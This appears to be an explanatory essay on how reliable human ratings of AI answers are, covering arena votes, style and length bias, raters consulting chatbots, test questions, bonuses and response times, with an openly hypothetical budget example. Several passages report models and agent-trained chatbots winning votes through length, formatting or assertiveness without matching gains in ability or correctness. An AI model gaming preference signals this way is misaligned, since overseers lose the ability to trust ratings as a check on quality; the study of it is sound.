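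Companies have mostly responded to questions about working conditions by pointing to their contractors. When Fraizer (2025), in *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union*, asked about raters at GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary, Google replied that Hitachi was responsible for their conditions. GlobalLogic declined to comment. Fraizer reports that GlobalLogic's content moderators had to maintain 97% accuracy while a new rule stopped them from asking each other too many questions. Because colleagues can explain how to apply a guideline, such a rule could cause mistakes that a longer deadline wouldn't fix.

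### Votes with no deadline

Members of the public who vote on AI answers are unpaid and have no deadline. On Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, a visitor writes a prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models. The visitor can continue the conversation before picking the better answer, declaring a tie or rejecting both, according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026). Visitors may know what a good answer looks like because they chose the question, but people often ask a question because they don't know the answer.

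*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) lists several of the site's safeguards, including bot detection and a limit on votes from each internet address. These make it harder to rig the results, but they wouldn't catch a real person who votes after only glancing at the answers.

A similar site run for a research project gives some idea of how many votes are careless. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) counted a vote only if the voter had taken long enough to read both answers, and they removed votes that looked unreliable for other reasons. In the first round, 1,291 of 1,685 votes passed both checks, so at most 23% were too fast, compared with at most 9% in the second round. Voters who stayed on the page long enough may still not have read both answers, and checking an answer takes longer than reading it.

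Expert re-checks of public votes have had very different results. Surge AI analyzed 500 votes from the LMArena leaderboard and disagreed with 52% of them. Surge sells rating work, so it has a commercial interest in making free votes look bad. The figure is also surprisingly high, because two people who each picked A or B at random would disagree only half the time. Either ties account for many of the disagreements, or Surge judged the answers by a very different standard from the voters.

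By contrast, *Can Large Models Fool the Eye?* (2025) reports that experts agreed with public voters on 84% to 89% of 150 comparisons of AI-made animations of moving figures. Anyone can see within seconds whether a figure walks naturally, but a reader who doesn't already know a historical date has to look it up to tell whether it is right.

### Length, formatting and confidence

Public voters tend to favor longer answers. In the first round of RSI Arena, the longer answer won 72% of the votes that had a winner. This alone doesn't show that length misled voters, because longer answers may be more complete, and better models may write more.

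Huang and colleagues estimated how much each feature of an answer's style affected votes after accounting for which models were competing. In the first round, bulleted or numbered lists and bold text clearly helped, while the effect of length was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In the second round, length and lists clearly helped and bold text made no difference. Good formatting can make an answer easier to use, so some of the votes it won may have been sensible.

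In the second round, AI agents also used public votes to train ten chatbots they had built. Each agent received the votes on its own chatbot and had three days to improve it. Eight of the ten moved closer in the human ratings to a reference model made by Nvidia, even after the adjustment for style. But their scores on tests of ability hardly changed (the median gain was two points on a scale where 100 is the reference model's level), and chatbots that gained more in the human ratings did not tend to gain more on the tests.

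The median answer from the chatbot that improved most grew from 61 tokens, or about 45 words, to 508 tokens after the extra training. Its expected share of votes against the reference model, adjusted for style, rose from 23% to 45%. Some of this gain must be real improvement, since 45 words is too short for many questions, but the votes don't measure how much of the added text was correct.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had models write answers in more and less assertive styles. Crowd workers were less likely to notice factual errors in the more assertive answers. The researchers also found preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models more assertive. The approval formula predicts this if an assertive tone is easier to learn than the right answer.

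### Raters who ask a chatbot

Some crowd workers save effort by giving the task to an AI. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to summarize medical abstracts. They estimated from the text and the workers' keystrokes that 33% to 46% had used a language model. In a later experiment, Veselovsky and other colleagues estimated that about 30% had used one. Asking workers not to use AI and making copying and pasting harder roughly halved that figure.

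Those workers were writing summaries, and chatbots save more effort on writing than on choosing between two answers. The rate of chatbot use could therefore be lower among raters. It is also harder to measure, because a click on "A is better" leaves no text to analyze.

If raters consult chatbots, hiring several raters for each answer gives less protection than it seems to. Suppose 40% of raters ask the same chatbot and copy its verdict. In a group of three, at least two will copy it on 35% of answers, so its verdict will be the majority verdict. Earlier experiments with AI judges showed that a persuasive wrong answer can fool these models as well as people.

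### More output than people can check

Even people who intend to check AI output carefully may not manage it if the output arrives too fast. *We Ran a Research Sprint with AI* (Sankaran and Banerjee, 2026) describes an exercise in which three teams of four AI researchers had 100 minutes to produce a scientific paper with chatbots and coding tools. Silent observers noted what each team did with the AI's output. In 33 recorded exchanges, the teams accepted the output once, modified it five times and never rejected it. The observers recorded no decision for the other 27.

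The teams may have checked some of these 27 pieces of work without the observers recording it, either because people judged the output privately or because the observers were too busy to write everything down. The teams' own comments are more informative. One team wrote that it had "no time to consume AI generated results" and make informed decisions about them. Two of the three said the deadline had led them to keep going instead of making sure the work was good. About half an hour in, one of these two teams decided not to use AI to design its experiment, the stage where a mistake would have been hardest to undo.

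Sankaran and Banerjee had no comparison group without AI or with a longer deadline, so they can't tell whether the AI or a lack of time caused the problem. Nobody scored the quality of the papers either. But the teams' experience resembles that of the code reviewers whose workload doubled. A company that generates more answers without hiring more raters will leave them less time for each answer, even if it sets no time limit.

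### Test questions and bonuses

Golden questions, which are hidden test items, work better when raters can't easily recognize them. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, 90 people on the website Prolific compared pairs of AI answers. Some golden questions were realistic comparisons with a clear winner, while others contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option".

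The researchers then split raters into those who got every test question right and those who missed at least one, and compared the two groups' accuracy on the remaining questions. The gap was wider with the realistic test questions, so these were better at identifying careful raters. An instruction to select the first option is easy to spot, and a rater can follow it without reading anything else. The researchers compared only two kinds of test question, so their results don't show how much a bonus improves raters' work.

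The researchers chose the realistic questions by taking the comparisons on which a reward model was most certain. On most of six datasets, the model's preferences matched the human labels in more than 90% of the tenth of comparisons on which it was most certain. This method is inexpensive, but it could be circular. If the reward model has learned to favor long or confident answers, the test may reward raters for doing the same and penalize those who notice the error.

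A test can also be so easy that almost everybody passes. On RSI Arena, voters passed 100 of 102 checks in which one answer was off-topic. Entry tests can be stricter. For *HPSv3* (2025), a dataset of preferences between images, people had to match professional artists' choices on at least 16 of 20 pairs before they could start. Twenty pairs are enough to exclude guessers, who would pass about once in 170 attempts, but too few to rank competent people, since someone who agreed with the artists 80% of the time would still fail 37% of the time.

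Many preferences have no right answer to test against. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, propose measuring whether raters agree with themselves. In their model, a rater treats some comparisons carefully and flips a coin on the others. Suppose the rater is careful on a share *η* of comparisons and always gives the same answer when careful. If the company asks the same question twice, the two answers will match with probability

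agreement = (1 + *η*²) / 2

A rater who is careful half the time will repeat their own choice on 62.5% of pairs, and one who is careful 90% of the time will do so on 90.5%. The experts who compared paintings repeated their choices on 78.3% to 93.3% of pairs, which corresponds to being careful on 75% to 93% of them. They were probably more careful than that, since an attentive person can change their mind about two equally good paintings.

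For *SciArena* (2025), a voting site for AI answers about scientific literature, experts judged some examples again at least two weeks later, and their preferences were stable. Such consistency doesn't show that a rater is right, because a rater who believes invented statistics every time would be just as consistent.

Liu and colleagues also compare paying raters a fixed bonus for passing a quality check with paying a bonus that rises in proportion to their score. Both leave the company worse off than if it could observe raters' effort directly. With the proportional bonus, this loss is inversely proportional to the number of answers checked, so going from 25 checks to 100 cuts it by about 75%. With the fixed bonus, the same increase cuts it by only about 58%. A rater who is confident of passing a fixed threshold has no reason to try harder, while a proportional bonus always pays a little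 more for better work.

These schemes all address effort. As with the students in Nairobi, a bonus would do little to help a rater who can't see what is wrong with an answer. Companies could test for that weakness by planting persuasive errors, as OpenAI's contractors did when they inserted subtle bugs into code. This would take more work than choosing questions with obvious answers, because somebody has to write each error and confirm that it is wrong.

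### What response times can reveal

A rating records which answer someone preferred, but not how strongly. Response time can help indicate the strength of a preference, since people usually decide faster when the choice seems clear. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, combined choices with response times, using a version of the diffusion model. In simulations based on three real datasets, their method learned preferences faster than one that used choices alone.

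The diffusion model also shows where this could go wrong. Suppose a rater stops once the evidence is strong enough, and judges 88% of a certain kind of answer correctly. If the evidence is only a quarter as strong, accuracy drops to 62% and the average decision takes about 29% longer, so a slow response is a sign of doubt. But if evidence of the original strength points the wrong way, as it does for a persuasive wrong answer, accuracy is 12% and the average time is the same as in the first case, so speed reflects how convincing the evidence was, whichever verdict it favored.

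A company that gives more weight to quick ratings would also give more weight to raters who were quickly persuaded. In the experiment on AI-written assertions, programmers who approved a wrong assertion took less time on average than those who caught it, which fits this concern. Response times seem safer to use for learning what people like than for deciding whether an answer is true. They also need adjusting for the length of the answer, each rater's usual speed, and breaks.

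### How to spend 100 rater-hours

Suppose a company has 100 hours of rating time, or 6,000 minutes. It could collect a single one-minute rating for each of 6,000 answers. It could instead choose 1,200 answers and either collect five one-minute ratings of each or pay one person to spend five minutes on each.

In this hypothetical example, the 1,200 answers are of three types. On 900 ordinary answers, raters make mistakes at random. Another 200 contain a hidden flaw that most people miss if they have one minute but find if they have five. The last 100 contain a mistake that raters don't know enough to detect reliably, however long they look. The percentages below are invented or calculated from invented ones.

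| | 900 ordinary answers | 200 with a buried flaw | 100 beyond the raters' knowledge | All 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One one-minute rating | 75% | 30% | 40% | 65% |
| Majority of five one-minute ratings | 90% | 16% | 32% | 73% |
| One five-minute rating | 85% | 75% | 40% | 80% |

On ordinary answers, where people make different mistakes, a majority vote of quick raters is more accurate than even a single slow rating. But most raters make the same mistake on answers with a buried flaw, so the majority is wrong more often than an individual. One quick rater approves 70% of these answers, and a majority of five approves 84%.

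If all the other answers were ordinary, voting would be the better choice when fewer than about 7% had a buried flaw, and slow ratings would be better above that share. A company whose model was trained on quick approvals can't assume that the share is small.

Rating 6,000 different answers once each gives the reward model more variety to learn from, and the model can average out random mistakes across similar answers. But it will also learn that raters approve answers with hidden flaws 70% of the time, and more ratings of the same kind will only make that estimate more precise.

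Keeping only the answers on which raters agree doesn't help either. *HPSv3* had between 9 and 19 people judge each image pair and used only pairs with very high agreement. This makes sense when the aim is to learn which images people like. But in the example, if the company kept only unanimous verdicts from five quick raters, about 99% of the verdicts it kept on answers with a buried flaw would be wrong.

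A company could instead use quick ratings to decide where to spend more time. Suppose two people each spend a minute on every answer, and a third spends five minutes on those where they disagree. This takes about 79 hours and gets 76% of the verdicts right, so it is more accurate than five quick votes and takes fewer hours. But it is still less accurate than rating everything slowly, because the two quick raters agree on 58% of the answers with a buried flaw and are usually wrong when they do. Sending the disagreements to specialists would help with answers beyond ordinary raters' knowledge, but the specialists would never see the wrong answers that both raters had approved.

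The company could use some of the 21 hours it saved to check a random sample of the answers the quick raters agreed on. Checking 100 answers for five minutes each would take a little over eight hours and find about 10 with a buried flaw that both quick raters had approved.
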